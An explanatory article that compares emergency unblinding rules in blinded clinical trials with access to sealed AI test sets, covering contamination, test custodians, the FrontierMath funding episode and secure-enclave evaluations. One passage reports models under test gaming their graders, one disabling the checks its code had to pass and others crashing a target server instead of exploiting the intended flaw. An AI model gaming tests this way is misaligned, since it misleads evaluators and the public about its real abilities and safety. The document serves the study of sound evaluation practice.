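# Code-break procedures for sealed AI test sets: when early access is justified and how to document it

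## Blinded trials and sealed AI tests

A code-break, or emergency unblinding, discloses one participant's treatment before a clinical trial ends because that participant's care requires it. Tests of AI models also depend on secrecy, because a test measures little once the people training the model have seen the questions. Many test-makers therefore keep a sealed test set, meaning questions, answers or grading code that they withhold from whoever trains the model under test. Clinical trials have written rules for code-breaks, but nobody appears to have published such rules for sealed AI tests.

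### How a blinded trial works

A typical blinded trial tested omega-3 capsules in people with multiple sclerosis. Patients were randomly assigned to take either omega-3 or a placebo, a look-alike capsule. According to *Omega‐3 Fatty Acids Supplementation and Neuroprotection, Inflammation, Fatigue, and Physical Activity*, the placebo closely matched the omega-3 capsules in colour, smell, bottle and the way patients took it, so neither patients nor researchers knew who was in which group. Keeping people unaware of the group assignments is called blinding. A trial is double-blind if it blinds both the patients and the investigators, who run the trial and look after its participants.

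A blinded trial keeps a treatment code, a list that links each participant's number to a treatment, so that the results can be analysed. Breaking the code means looking up an entry early.

Knowing which treatment a patient was assigned can distort a trial even when everyone is honest. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, describes several ways this can happen. A doctor who knows that a patient is taking the real drug may rate the patient's fatigue as milder, and the risk is greatest for subjective outcomes like this. A doctor who knows that a patient is taking the placebo may compensate by changing the dose of another drug. Patients who learn that they are taking the placebo may leave the trial.

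It is hard to say how much this matters in any one trial. *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, an analysis of a trial of spinal manipulation for pain, compared participants who had stayed blind with those who had not. Among the blinded participants, average pain after four weeks was 3 points lower with the real treatment than with the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the unblinded, it was 26.9 points lower. Bias does not necessarily explain the whole gap, because the groups were small (only 11 blinded people had the real treatment) and the results can affect what patients guess, since someone whose pain does not improve has good reason to suspect placebo. Still, the review *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* cites a study of 228 meta-analyses that found exaggerated effects where participants and research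 teams knew the treatments.

Blinding is meant to withhold information from people whose knowledge of it could bias the result, not from everyone. *SPIRIT 2025* generally discourages blinding the data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews results during the trial and can advise the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) to change or stop it. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European text of an international standard, investigators should also be able to break the code in an emergency from the first day of the trial.

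### How a held-out test works

The developer is the organisation that trains an AI model on training data, from which the model learns patterns. To find out whether the model has learned to solve a kind of problem or has only memorised examples, someone tries it on test data, which consists of items that were not in the training data. An item is one question, prompt or task, with its answer or grading rule. A collection of items kept out of training is a held-out test set. Some held-out sets are public and are protected only by the developer's care not to train on them. A sealed set depends less on that care because the developer does not have the items.

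Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 school algebra problems and tests it on 200 others. If the model solves 180, it can probably do algebra of that kind. If the 200 had been among the 10,000, the model could have gotten the same score by recalling the answers.

Contamination occurs when test material reaches the model's training or influences the developer's design choices, which can raise the score without raising the ability. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) gives an early example from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones.

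Test items can also influence a model through design choices, which is easier to overlook because no test question has to enter the training data. A developer who has read the items can commission training examples that resemble them, or choose between two versions of a model by asking which would do better on similar questions. Evaluators, the people or organisations that run the tests, can make the same mistake when they adjust the wording of prompts to get a model's best performance, as they often do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, tells them to make such adjustments on one part of the items, typically 70 to 80 percent, and to report results only on a separate part that they do not look at meanwhile. It ranks failure to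 keep tuning and reporting separate among the most common and consequential mistakes in evaluation. An evaluator who makes this mistake is in much the same position as the doctor who knows which treatment a patient is receiving. Good faith does not help much, because people cannot choose to be unaffected by something they have read.

AI tests also leak in a way that school exams do not. Truong and colleagues point out that human test-takers have limited memories, but an evaluator who tests a model over the internet has to send the full text of each item to the model's provider, which may log it. Each run therefore risks a leak. The rules of *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate computer screens, forbid testing on the private items if the provider cannot give an adequate guarantee about keeping or reusing them.

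Evaluators have traditionally relied on contracts and promises not to log to keep test prompts private, but a newer method borrows the term "double-blind" from clinical trials. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Google model inside a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even its operator cannot read what it processes. The developer could not see the evaluator's prompts, and the evaluator could not see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This differs from the medical sense of "double-blind", in which the same fact is hidden from both patient and investigator.

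### Developer, evaluator, custodian

The evaluator may work inside or outside the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes what developers and external evaluators keep from each other. Developers keep their weights, training methods and the details of their safeguards private, while evaluators do the same with their datasets and sometimes their scoring methods. Each side may need access to some of the other's private information.

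The custodian is whoever holds the sealed test set and controls access to it. This is often the evaluator, as with SecureBio, an organisation that assesses models for biological risk and keeps its own private test sets. It can also be a third party. In its *AITE Overview*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a programme in which it takes datasets from one group of participants and models from another, and runs the tests itself as a neutral host.

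The roles in a sealed AI test correspond only roughly to those in a blinded trial. The developer resembles the sponsor, since both have a large stake in a good result, and the custodian resembles whoever keeps the treatment code. But no one in an AI test corresponds to the patient. A doctor breaks the code for the sake of someone in the trial, whereas anyone a faulty AI model endangers is almost certainly outside the test and has never heard of it.

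### What there is to see

"Access to the test" can mean several things, some more damaging than others. Truong and colleagues divide a test into the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an output matches the key, and the method of combining the marks into one score.

A developer gains a lot from seeing a test question, even without its answer. Anyone can work out the answer to a school algebra question in a minute. Seeing the question does less harm when it is a research problem that took an expert a week, because the answer is hard to work out, though the developer still learns what to practise.

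A model that has seen the answer to a test question can simply recall it, and a model can sometimes find the answer without the developer's help. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases such as a model that is asked to repair software and looks up a later version that already contains the fix. It distinguishes this from "grader gaming", in which the model exploits the way its work is marked. One model under test disabled the checks that its code had to pass. Others crashed a target server when the task was to break into it through a particular flaw. A developer who has the grading code can produce a similar result more slowly, by training the model towards whatever earns marks.

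A single average score over hundreds of items is almost harmless to release, but results for individual items can reveal answers. A developer that sees its model answered "B" to item 14 and was marked correct now knows the answer to that item. The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents on electrical engineering, publishes only summaries for this reason. Unusually, it stores no questions. A public program generates the cases from a secret random number, so anyone can inspect how the test works, but anyone who learned the number could produce every case.

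Averages can also mislead when a developer collects enough of them, even if it never reads a test item. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report that one leading lab tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the one that scored highest.

### Capability tests and safety tests

A capability benchmark measures how well a model performs certain tasks. A safety test set measures how likely the model is to behave in a certain way, or whether its safeguards hold when someone tries to bypass them. Trask and colleagues used sealed safety prompts in the Google pilot, including a set from Singapore's AI safety institute designed to elicit content harmful in that country's context. The two categories overlap. For example, a test of hacking skill measures a capability, but people run it mostly out of concern for safety.

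Contamination affects capability tests and safety tests differently. A developer who has seen a capability item can teach the model the answer, which leads the public to overrate the model's skill. If the item is a safety prompt, the developer can teach the model to refuse it without changing how the model responds to a hundred similar prompts. The safety score then improves while the hazard stays about the same. This is arguably the worse error, because people may release or rely on a model based on that score.

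Safety test items may also contain dangerous information. Bucknall and colleagues note that a cybersecurity test set can contain sensitive information whose leak would matter for national security. Sealing such a set protects the public as well as the validity of the score. An opening, meaning any disclosure of sealed items to the developer before the planned release, could therefore be acceptable for one of these purposes but reckless for the other.

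### When the seal gets in the way

An outside evaluator running a sealed safety set might find a prompt that reliably gets working instructions for an attack out of a model already in wide use. If the evaluator shares nothing, the test remains uncontaminated, but the developer cannot easily fix a fault it cannot reproduce. If the evaluator hurriedly sends over the whole set, the developer may well fix the fault, but nobody will know which of the developer's later scores to trust. A doctor treating an unconscious participant in a blinded trial faces a similar choice but, unlike the evaluator, has a procedure for making it.

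The published rules for sealed AI tests come close to covering a developer's request for early access to an item, but none does. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an exam for language models in which only a small committee can see the tasks until scoring is over. If a scoring bug turns up, the organisers disclose it, correct the code and rerun every submission, but developers have no way to ask for an item. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for measuring business AI systems, sets aside about 30 percent of each group of tasks as a reserve, which a test run may use only after an operator gives explicit acknowledgment. Anyone who reseals the evaluation software must record why. This protocol is the closest to a code-break rule, but it governs the use of items in testing, not their disclosure to a developer. The operator also works for the party that publishes the benchmark, as the protocol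 states.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published code-break rule for sealed AI tests. The rules for AI tests in the following sections are based on clinical practice, and they are proposals except where a named organisation already applies them.

Code-break procedures for sealed AI tests cannot be copied directly from blinded trials. When a doctor breaks the code for one participant, the other participants' entries normally remain secret, and the damage ends with the trial. But a test item disclosed by a code break stays exposed for every model the developer trains afterwards. A custodian can plan for this loss by keeping a reserve of items that no model has ever seen and using some of them to replace the exposed ones.

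## How an emergency code-break works in a clinical trial

A participant in a blinded trial who falls seriously ill may be treated at night, far from the trial clinic, by a doctor who has never heard of the trial. That doctor can find out what the participant has been taking only if the trial's organizers have arranged in advance for someone to hold the treatment code, answer the phone at any hour and decide which callers to believe.

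### What the guideline asks for

The ICH E6(R3) guideline divides responsibility for code-breaks between the investigator and the sponsor. In the European Medicines Agency's text, investigators should break the code only as the trial's written plan (the protocol) allows. In an emergency, they should be able to do so "without undue delay and hindrance", and should then promptly document the unblinding and explain it to the sponsor. They should also explain any accidental unblinding.

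The sponsor has to give investigators a way to identify one sick participant's treatment quickly without learning anyone else's. The sponsor should also have a process for preventing and detecting improper unblinding, and written procedures stating who gets unblinded, when and why, and who stays blinded. The emergency procedure should generally be documented before the trial starts.

Data systems can reveal a participant's treatment, just as an opened envelope can, so the guideline has a separate section on them. Those who run the trial should define and document who may see unblinded information. Sponsor staff who deal with the trial sites should normally not see it. Whoever manages the computer systems should match each user's access to that person's duties, record when it began, and revoke it once the person no longer needs it. Every unblinding should be recorded, planned or not. If it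 was unplanned, someone should also assess how it affected the trial's results and act if necessary.

These provisions are in an annex to the guideline, and sponsors may depart from them if they can justify a different approach. The guideline's broader principles can be legally binding. *UK-specific annotations to ICH E6(R3)*, a British government guide, explains that UK law requires every trial of a medicine to follow them, whether or not the sponsor wants a licence for the drug. The UK adopted the current version of the guideline on 28 April 2026. Sponsors still have plenty of room on the practical questions, and their protocols differ.

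### From the emergency card to the final report

One trial can illustrate the steps. *Low-dose intravenous immunoglobulin treatment for complex regional pain syndrome (LIPS)* (Goebel, Shenker and colleagues, 2014) describes a plan to test infusions of immunoglobulin, a blood product made of antibodies, in 108 people with long-lasting limb pain at seven British pain clinics. The placebo was salt water with a little albumin, a blood protein, added so it would foam like the real drug.

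On the day clinic staff randomise a patient, the computer system sends two emails. One tells the study team only that the patient is in the trial. The other tells the hospital pharmacy which treatment to dispense, with a copy to an emergency code-break service at Guy's Medical Toxicology Unit. The pharmacy and the service can therefore look up the patient's treatment, but the doctors who assess the patient cannot. The patient goes home with a card with a 24-hour code-break number on it.

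Suppose that a week after her first infusion a participant arrives at an emergency department on a Saturday night, pale and exhausted. A blood test suggests that her immune system is attacking her red blood cells. Immunoglobulin can interfere with that test, however, because the infusion itself contains antibodies. If she had the placebo, the doctor can rule out that explanation. If she had the drug, the result may be misleading. (The patient is invented, but the protocol does list this interference.)

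The doctor calls the number on the card. Because the doctor is not on the research team, the service first tries to reach a team member to verify the request. This sensibly guards against callers who are merely curious or have misunderstood the trial. But Goebel and colleagues give no rule for what happens if nobody on the team answers, which could plausibly occur on a Saturday night.

Under the protocol, unblinding should also occur only if the patient's immediate care depends on knowing the treatment and the question cannot wait until the next working day. Whether the hypothetical patient meets this test depends on whether knowing her treatment would change the care her doctor gives before Monday.

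If the service breaks the code, it keeps a record of the patient's study number, the date, who broke the code and why, and informs the trial manager. On a weekday the hospital pharmacist could give the same answer, probably faster, but Goebel and colleagues prefer the central service even in office hours because it leaves a full audit trail.

The patient stays in the trial after a code-break. Her doctors stop the study drug only if there is a clinical reason to, and the researchers keep collecting her data on the usual schedule unless she refuses. They analyze her results with the group she was randomly assigned to, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving out patients who needed a code-break could make a harmful drug look better than it is, because many of them will have reacted badly to something.

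Keeping her in the trial preserves her data but cannot restore the blinding. The main outcome in LIPS is subjective, a pain score that patients write in a diary each day. One unblinded diary among 108 will not change the result much, but several in the same group might.

The last step is to count the code-breaks. *A double-blind randomised controlled investigation into the efficacy of Mirococept (APT070)* (Kassimatis, Qasem et al., 2017) describes how this was planned for EMPIRIKAL, a kidney transplant trial that would enrol patients in groups of 80. The trials office would collect and count all the code-break reports at each interim review and again at the end. Some trials also send every unblinding, including accidental ones, to the data monitoring committee and list them in the final report. The guideline is less strict. Under it, sponsors should summarise important quality problems in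 the trial report, so a single well-handled code-break might not appear there.

### Self-service and mediated systems

In LIPS, the doctor has to go through another person to get the code. Other trials let the investigator look up the treatment directly. Sealed Envelope, a company that runs randomisation systems for trials, offers both arrangements and describes them on its page *Code breaking*. In the self-service version, an investigator logs in, enters the participant's randomisation number and sees the treatment at once. In the mediated version, the investigator contacts an intermediary, such as a trial coordinator or an on-call clinician, who enters details about the patient and the reason for the request. The system then sends the treatment to the investigator by email or fax, and the intermediary never sees it.

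Self-service code-breaking is faster and does not depend on anyone else being available, but it leaves the decision to one person under pressure. A mediator can ask whether knowing the treatment would change anything, and can stay blinded while doing so, but adds a step during an emergency. Either approach can leave a record. Sealed Envelope logs all activity on its system and can notify the trial's coordinators of each new code-break. Logging shows who accessed the allocation but does not prevent access.

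Protocols differ on who should decide. In EMPIRIKAL, a 24-hour service holds the codes in envelopes and accepts requests only from medical doctors, who may be emergency doctors or family doctors with no connection to the trial. The service tells the trials office about each request on the next working day, including whether it unblinded the participant, so the office also learns about refused requests.

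The follow-up trial, EMPIRIKAL-2, uses the same service but puts more weight on speed. Its protocol, *Multicentre, multi-arm, double-blind randomised placebo-controlled dose-finding trial investigating the safety and Efficacy*, gives the investigator and the treating physician the "primary right" to break the blind at any time in an emergency, without first getting the trial team's agreement.

*StratosPHere 2*, a trial of two drugs for an inherited form of high blood pressure in the lungs, restricts access more tightly. Requests go to on-call consultants at the hospital that sponsors the trial, and only those with the right training and permission can use the system. A specialist in the disease is well placed to judge whether the treatment matters to the patient's care. But the consultant works for the sponsor, which has an interest in keeping the trial blinded.

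Other protocols keep paper as a backup. In *Acipimox in Mitochondrial Myopathy (AIMM)*, a trial of a drug for a muscle disease, a medically qualified member of the trial team normally breaks the code through the randomisation system. If the system fails or no such person is available, the treating clinician can ask the hospital pharmacy for a sealed envelope, which is slower and more awkward to use than a website but works when the network is down.

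*Study of montelukast in children with sickle cell disease (SMILES)* has the narrowest rule, which makes the chief investigator alone responsible for breaking the code in an emergency. The investigator has immediate access to envelopes at the hospital, and an on-call pharmacist can help out of hours. This makes it very clear who is accountable, but the trial depends on reaching one person, and the person leading the research learns the treatment. A system with a blinded intermediary avoids both problems.

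### When knowing would help

A serious adverse event is one that kills a participant or threatens their life, puts them in hospital or keeps them there longer, causes lasting disability, or leads to a birth defect. Such an event does not automatically justify a code-break. The StratosPHere 2 protocol states that a serious event "should not routinely precipitate immediate unblinding". The participant's treatment may not depend on which capsules they were taking, as with a broken leg, which needs the same plaster either way.

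In StratosPHere 2, a confirmed case of poisoning by a study drug triggers the unblinding procedure. One of the two drugs, hydroxychloroquine, can cause convulsions and sudden cardiac arrest in overdose. The recommended treatment includes activated charcoal and possibly diazepam, which would be pointless for a patient who had swallowed placebo tablets. Hydroxychloroquine comes as tablets and the other drug as a liquid, each with its own matching placebo, so if the patient took tablets, the doctor only needs the code to find out whether they contained hydroxychloroquine.

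EMPIRIKAL-2 has a similar test. Investigators should break the blind only when the information is "clearly necessary" for the participant's medical care, and should look for an alternative first. One alternative is to treat the patient as if they had received the drug. This keeps the blind intact, and it works when that treatment would be harmless to someone who had received the placebo.

Doctors sometimes break the code even when knowing the treatment would not change the patient's care. In Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, Eduardo Ayala and Neil MacKillop of the drug company Pfizer describe a case from a trial of prostate drugs in Spain. Four hours after a participant's first dose, his blood pressure fell to 101/65, and the investigator called the sponsor in a panic to ask what he was taking. The sponsor's research associate replied that the treatment was the same for any such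 fall in blood pressure. The investigator said that emergency staff would need to know if the man's heart stopped, and that he would like to tell the patient anyway. When the man's blood pressure reached 91/60, the investigator opened the code. He then gave intravenous fluids, which he would have done without opening it, and the patient recovered within an hour.

Ayala and MacKillop suggest some reasons an investigator might do this. He may have distrusted the new drug, or felt awkward about referring a patient to a colleague without being able to name the treatment. They add that some investigators believe a code-break is compulsory after any serious adverse event. They mostly recommend preparation. Sponsors should repeatedly tell investigators which reactions to expect and how to treat them. Investigators should put the same advice in the patient's clinical records, so that an outside doctor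 has less reason to ask for the code.

The article also advises sponsors to urge investigators to make every effort to consult the trial's clinical manager first. This advice is harder to defend today because under the current guideline, which came later, an investigator should face no undue delay or hindrance in breaking the code. A quick call to a colleague is probably fine, but a rule that made the doctor wait for the sponsor's permission would not be. Still, the Spanish case shows why someone might want such a rule. The doctor ignored the research associate's correct advice, and the project manager learned of the code-break from a voicemail.

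### Who stays blinded

A code-break does not have to unblind the research team. In the EMPIRIKAL trial, described by Kassimatis and colleagues, the trials office can tell the chief investigator and the local investigator that a doctor has asked for unblinding without telling them what the patient received. The investigators learn the treatment only if the patient's care requires it. The chief investigator and the trial statistician decide together whether the local investigator needs to know.

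AIMM has much the same rule. The local investigator should not need to learn which treatment the participant was on, because the investigator will probably see the participant again and record more results. In a small trial, someone who learned several participants' treatments might also begin to recognise a pattern of side effects and guess what the others were on.

In *Intravenous immunoglobulin and intravenous methylprednisolone as optimal induction treatment*, a trial in a chronic inflammatory nerve disease, a treating physician can ask for the code during the first 18 weeks if a patient needs extra or different treatment. The researchers complete all secondary outcome measurements before the pharmacist reveals the treatment, so the code-break cannot bias them. The trial then counts the patient as a treatment failure. Patients who are doing badly but do not need or want further treatment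 do not learn which treatment they received. This method suits a slow disease, but not an emergency such as convulsions, where treatment cannot wait for research tests.

Protocols also differ on whether a patient must stop taking the study drug after emergency unblinding. In AIMM and StratosPHere 2 the patient always stops, while in LIPS the patient stops only if there is a clinical reason. Always stopping is simpler and may be safer, but a patient whose illness had nothing to do with the trial could lose a drug that was helping. In AIMM, such patients can stay in the trial for follow-up.

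Accidental unblinding is harder to plan for because it doesn't start with a request. A pharmacist might leave the wrong label on a bottle, or a patient might compare experiences with another participant. The AIMM team planned to prevent one such accident by not enrolling close relatives at the same time, since the muscle disease they were studying runs in families. Goebel and colleagues promised only to deal with accidental unblinding case by case.

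### Unblinding for the regulator

Sponsors sometimes have to unblind a participant even though no doctor has asked, because the participant has had a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction (SUSAR). An event qualifies if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it, its nature or severity differs from what the product information describes, and it is serious in the sense given above.

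A sponsor needs the treatment code to determine whether the drug caused an event, because the drug cannot be the cause if the participant was taking a placebo. The StratosPHere 2 protocol therefore treats unblinding as necessary for reports of suspected unexpected serious adverse reactions (SUSARs), although it discourages unblinding for serious events in general.

In EMPIRIKAL-2, investigators must tell the trials office about a serious event within 24 hours. If the event is a suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction (SUSAR) that was fatal or life-threatening, the office must notify the regulator within seven days of the sponsor first learning of it, and send further details within another eight. For other SUSARs, the office has 15 days. These deadlines allow far more time than an emergency code-break, so the trial can control who learns which treatment the participant received.

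Under the guideline, sponsors should have a way to protect the rest of the trial during this process. *Oral flucloxacillin and phenoxymethylpenicillin versus flucloxacillin alone*, a trial of antibiotics for a skin infection, reveals only the affected participant's treatment, and only as far as necessary. In the nerve disease trial, the pharmacist tells an independent physician which treatment it is, and the coordinating investigator handles the request without finding out.

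Sending reports to fewer people also reduces leaks. In the UK, sponsors must report individual SUSARs to the medicines regulator but, according to the UK annotations, have no legal duty to send these reports to investigators or the ethics committee. EMPIRIKAL-2 still planned to inform its ethics committee.

Some trials could hardly stay blinded if every serious event led to a report of this kind. In a trial that counts heart attacks to see whether a drug prevents them, the sponsor might have to unblind a large share of the patients whose results matter most. The guideline lets sponsors agree on other arrangements with the regulator in advance. Serious events that the trial measures as outcomes can then be exempt from unblinding and rapid reporting, provided the protocol describes the arrangement.

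### Data monitoring committees

A data monitoring committee may see unblinded results for whole groups of patients, but its members do not treat those patients or run the trial. According to the guideline, the committee should have relevant expertise and written operating procedures, manage conflicts of interest, and document its decisions.

LIPS shows how a committee can use unblinded results without revealing the treatment groups to the people who run the analysis. Once half the patients have finished, a statistician compares the two groups without knowing which one had the drug. If the difference is statistically significant, the committee, which does know, checks its direction. If patients on immunoglobulin are in more pain than those on placebo, the committee can advise stopping the trial. The trial has no matching statistical rule for good results, but the committee may suggest stopping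 if the drug's benefit is overwhelming. The committee reports its advice to a separate steering committee, which oversees the trial.

Some committees are not told which group received which treatment. In AIMM, the committee's confidential reports label the two groups "A" and "B". The labels give little protection, because anyone who learned one participant's treatment and letter would know what both letters meant, but they do keep members from forming a view of the drug as soon as they start reading.

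StratosPHere 2 needs more elaborate protection because it uses interim results to make later participants more likely to receive whichever drug seems to work for their type of mutation. Calculating the new odds requires unblinded results, so a third statistician does it and also prepares the safety data for the committee, while the two main statisticians stay blinded. The team is also keeping some details of the calculation secret until the end so that investigators cannot predict what the next patient will get, because even a few correct guesses would matter in a trial with only about 40 participants.

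Committees can create problems if interim results influence the trial in unplanned ways. In a review of 586 published trials that reported interim analyses, 74 had used the interim data or the committee's recommendations for more than the usual monitoring. The reviewers thought this could have introduced bias in 28 trials, or about 5 percent of the total. Of these, 26 had continued to their planned end or beyond, as one would expect, because early knowledge can only distort results that are still to come.

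### How often codes are broken

Published counts of emergency code-breaks appear to be scarce. Trial protocols describe the procedure in detail, but they are written before the first patient enrols, so they don't record whether anyone used it. The tallies that Kassimatis and colleagues planned are the right kind of evidence, and similar tallies from a few hundred trials would be useful.

The closest available evidence is a review of 300 blinded trials, only 8 percent of which reported on the risk of unblinding. That risk includes more than emergency code-breaks, since people can also work out a treatment from its side effects or learn it by accident. Readers cannot tell whether the blinding held in the other 92 percent.

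The evidence on unnecessary requests is weaker still. Ayala and MacKillop, who write from inside a large drug company, describe the investigator eager to break the code as a familiar figure, and their experience is some evidence. But they describe only one case, which cannot show what share of code-breaks are needless. It is also unclear how often a doctor needed the code and could not get it in time. A trial that counted only completed code-breaks would miss those failures.

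## Who holds sealed test sets and what developers can see

In a clinical trial, a hospital pharmacist who gains nothing from a good result can hold the treatment code. Sealed AI tests have no standard custodian. Some developers hold the test themselves, some pay for one and own it, and some see only a score. A code-break rule matters only where the custodian has kept something from the developer, since a developer that already has the questions doesn't need to request them.

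### Tests inside the developer

Developers run many tests on their own models. Google evaluates its models throughout development and deployment, according to Isaac and colleagues, and brings in outside testers to find what its own staff miss. In-house testing is technically easiest because the questions and the model are already on the same company's computers. Trask and colleagues note that the few evaluators who get copies of a leading model's weights tend to have close ties to the developer, often as employees.

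An in-house test stays sealed only if the company keeps it away from the people who train the model, and outsiders usually can't tell whether this happens. Two colleagues can in effect open the test, probably without describing it that way, if a training engineer asks someone in evaluation which questions the new model got wrong and gets an answer.

### FrontierMath, a test the developer paid for

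Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, announced FrontierMath in November 2024, a collection of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist at least several hours to solve. OpenAI had paid for it, but few people outside the two organisations knew this.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned and owned all 300 problems. It had the statements and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, which Epoch was still finishing and for which OpenAI would receive only the statements. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. This let OpenAI study test problems that its competitors could not see.

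Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got an answer only in time for the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December. It then disclosed the partnership but not who could see the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that they had signed agreements to keep the problems secret and that most believed only Epoch would use their work. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch has since conceded that it should have informed them more systematically.

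The late disclosure mattered because of o3's score. OpenAI ran o3 on its own copy of the benchmark and announced that the model had solved about 25 percent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed the score but could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test. Tamay Besiroglu, also of Epoch, said the two organisations had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept this agreement. It was also too narrow, because OpenAI could have kept it and still used the problems to choose between versions of o3, which is also contamination.

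The economist Paul Romer thought the holdout was a sham. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that if Epoch can find mathematicians to solve a problem, OpenAI can pay other mathematicians to solve it too. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently.

He was wrong about the test. In April 2025 Epoch published its own result for o3, which was around 10 percent, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, so this does not show that OpenAI had lied. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems (180, against Epoch's 290). But Epoch's run was independent only in the sense that Epoch ran it, since OpenAI had the problem statements.

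Romer's point about statements holds up better, though I would not go as far as "sham".

Withholding the solutions prevents a company's engineers from accidentally training a model on them. It would not stop a determined cheat, because a large company could afford to have specialists solve 50 problems.

Epoch AI later withheld more from OpenAI. When Epoch published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems in the main set (Tiers 1–3) and the solutions to 237. It also had 28 of the 48 harder problems in Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Comparing scores on the shared and withheld Tier 4 problems gives a rough check for contamination. The table adds an earlier model's results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

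| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, its models should have done better on those than on the others, but in Tier 4 they did worse. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on them in Tiers 1–3, but with only 53 problems in the smaller group, a ten-point gap could easily be chance. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. The groups may also differ in difficulty, so this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that OpenAI trained on the problems.

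Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and refers readers to a separate conflict-of-interest statement for details. The benchmark has had 338 problems since Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch restricts access to the programs that check proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems offers access to these programs for a fee, on uniform terms and never exclusively. This treats competing developers equally, but every buyer can still see how solutions are checked.

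### Tests sent through the developer's interface

Once an evaluator sends questions to the developer's computers, the seal depends on contracts and promises not to log them.

Epoch carefully limited what developers could see when it tested a Google system for mathematical research. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems into Google's interface themselves and collected the answers, while the developers could see neither the problems nor the system's workspaces. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems.

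Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after the usual connection kept timing out. This sent all 48 problems through OpenAI's computers, including the 20 that Epoch was withholding from OpenAI. OpenAI may never have looked at them. But when an evaluator runs a test this way, the problems are "held out" only in the sense that the developer has promised not to look at them. Trask and colleagues warn that even an honest developer could accidentally include logged prompts in later training.

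### Tests run by a government body

In its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, NIST runs tests from outside contributors on models from outside developers. Under the road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July, each dataset comes with a task and must be one that nobody else can get. NIST publishes the scores with margins of uncertainty, so a developer learns how its model did and how it compares with others.

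The voluntary programme started with three tests and results from one model, and the first of its four planned phases will add only a few more. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the first tasks, which concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

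A neutral host has no product to promote, but both sides must trust it with their secrets. A company that spent heavily to train its model may be reluctant to do that. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted weights of a leading model just to protect a benchmark.

### Tests in a secure enclave

With a secure enclave, a developer and an evaluator can run a test without giving the model or the prompts to each other or to a host. In a pilot of this method, announced by Google in August 2026, two evaluators separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The nonprofit AVERI used safety prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed before.

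One side first rents the enclave, in this case on Google's cloud service. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.

Both sides then verify what software the enclave is running, a step called attestation. As the enclave starts up, it calculates a hash of each layer of software before running it. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file gives a different hash. The chip then signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secret numbers its manufacturer built into it, and anyone can use the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the signature is genuine. Each side compares the list with the hashes of the software it expects, and uploads its data only if they all match.

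Attestation shows which program is running, but that program could still send every prompt to Google, so both sides have to approve the code. Google submits the code that runs the model, the evaluator submits the code that runs the test, and each reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts that contain trade secrets, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

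Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test, releases the result to the agreed recipients, and shuts down. In the general design, it releases only summary scores. AVERI got more because its staff decrypted and graded the model's answers. OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. Google would have learned of a dangerous answer only if AVERI had chosen to disclose it.

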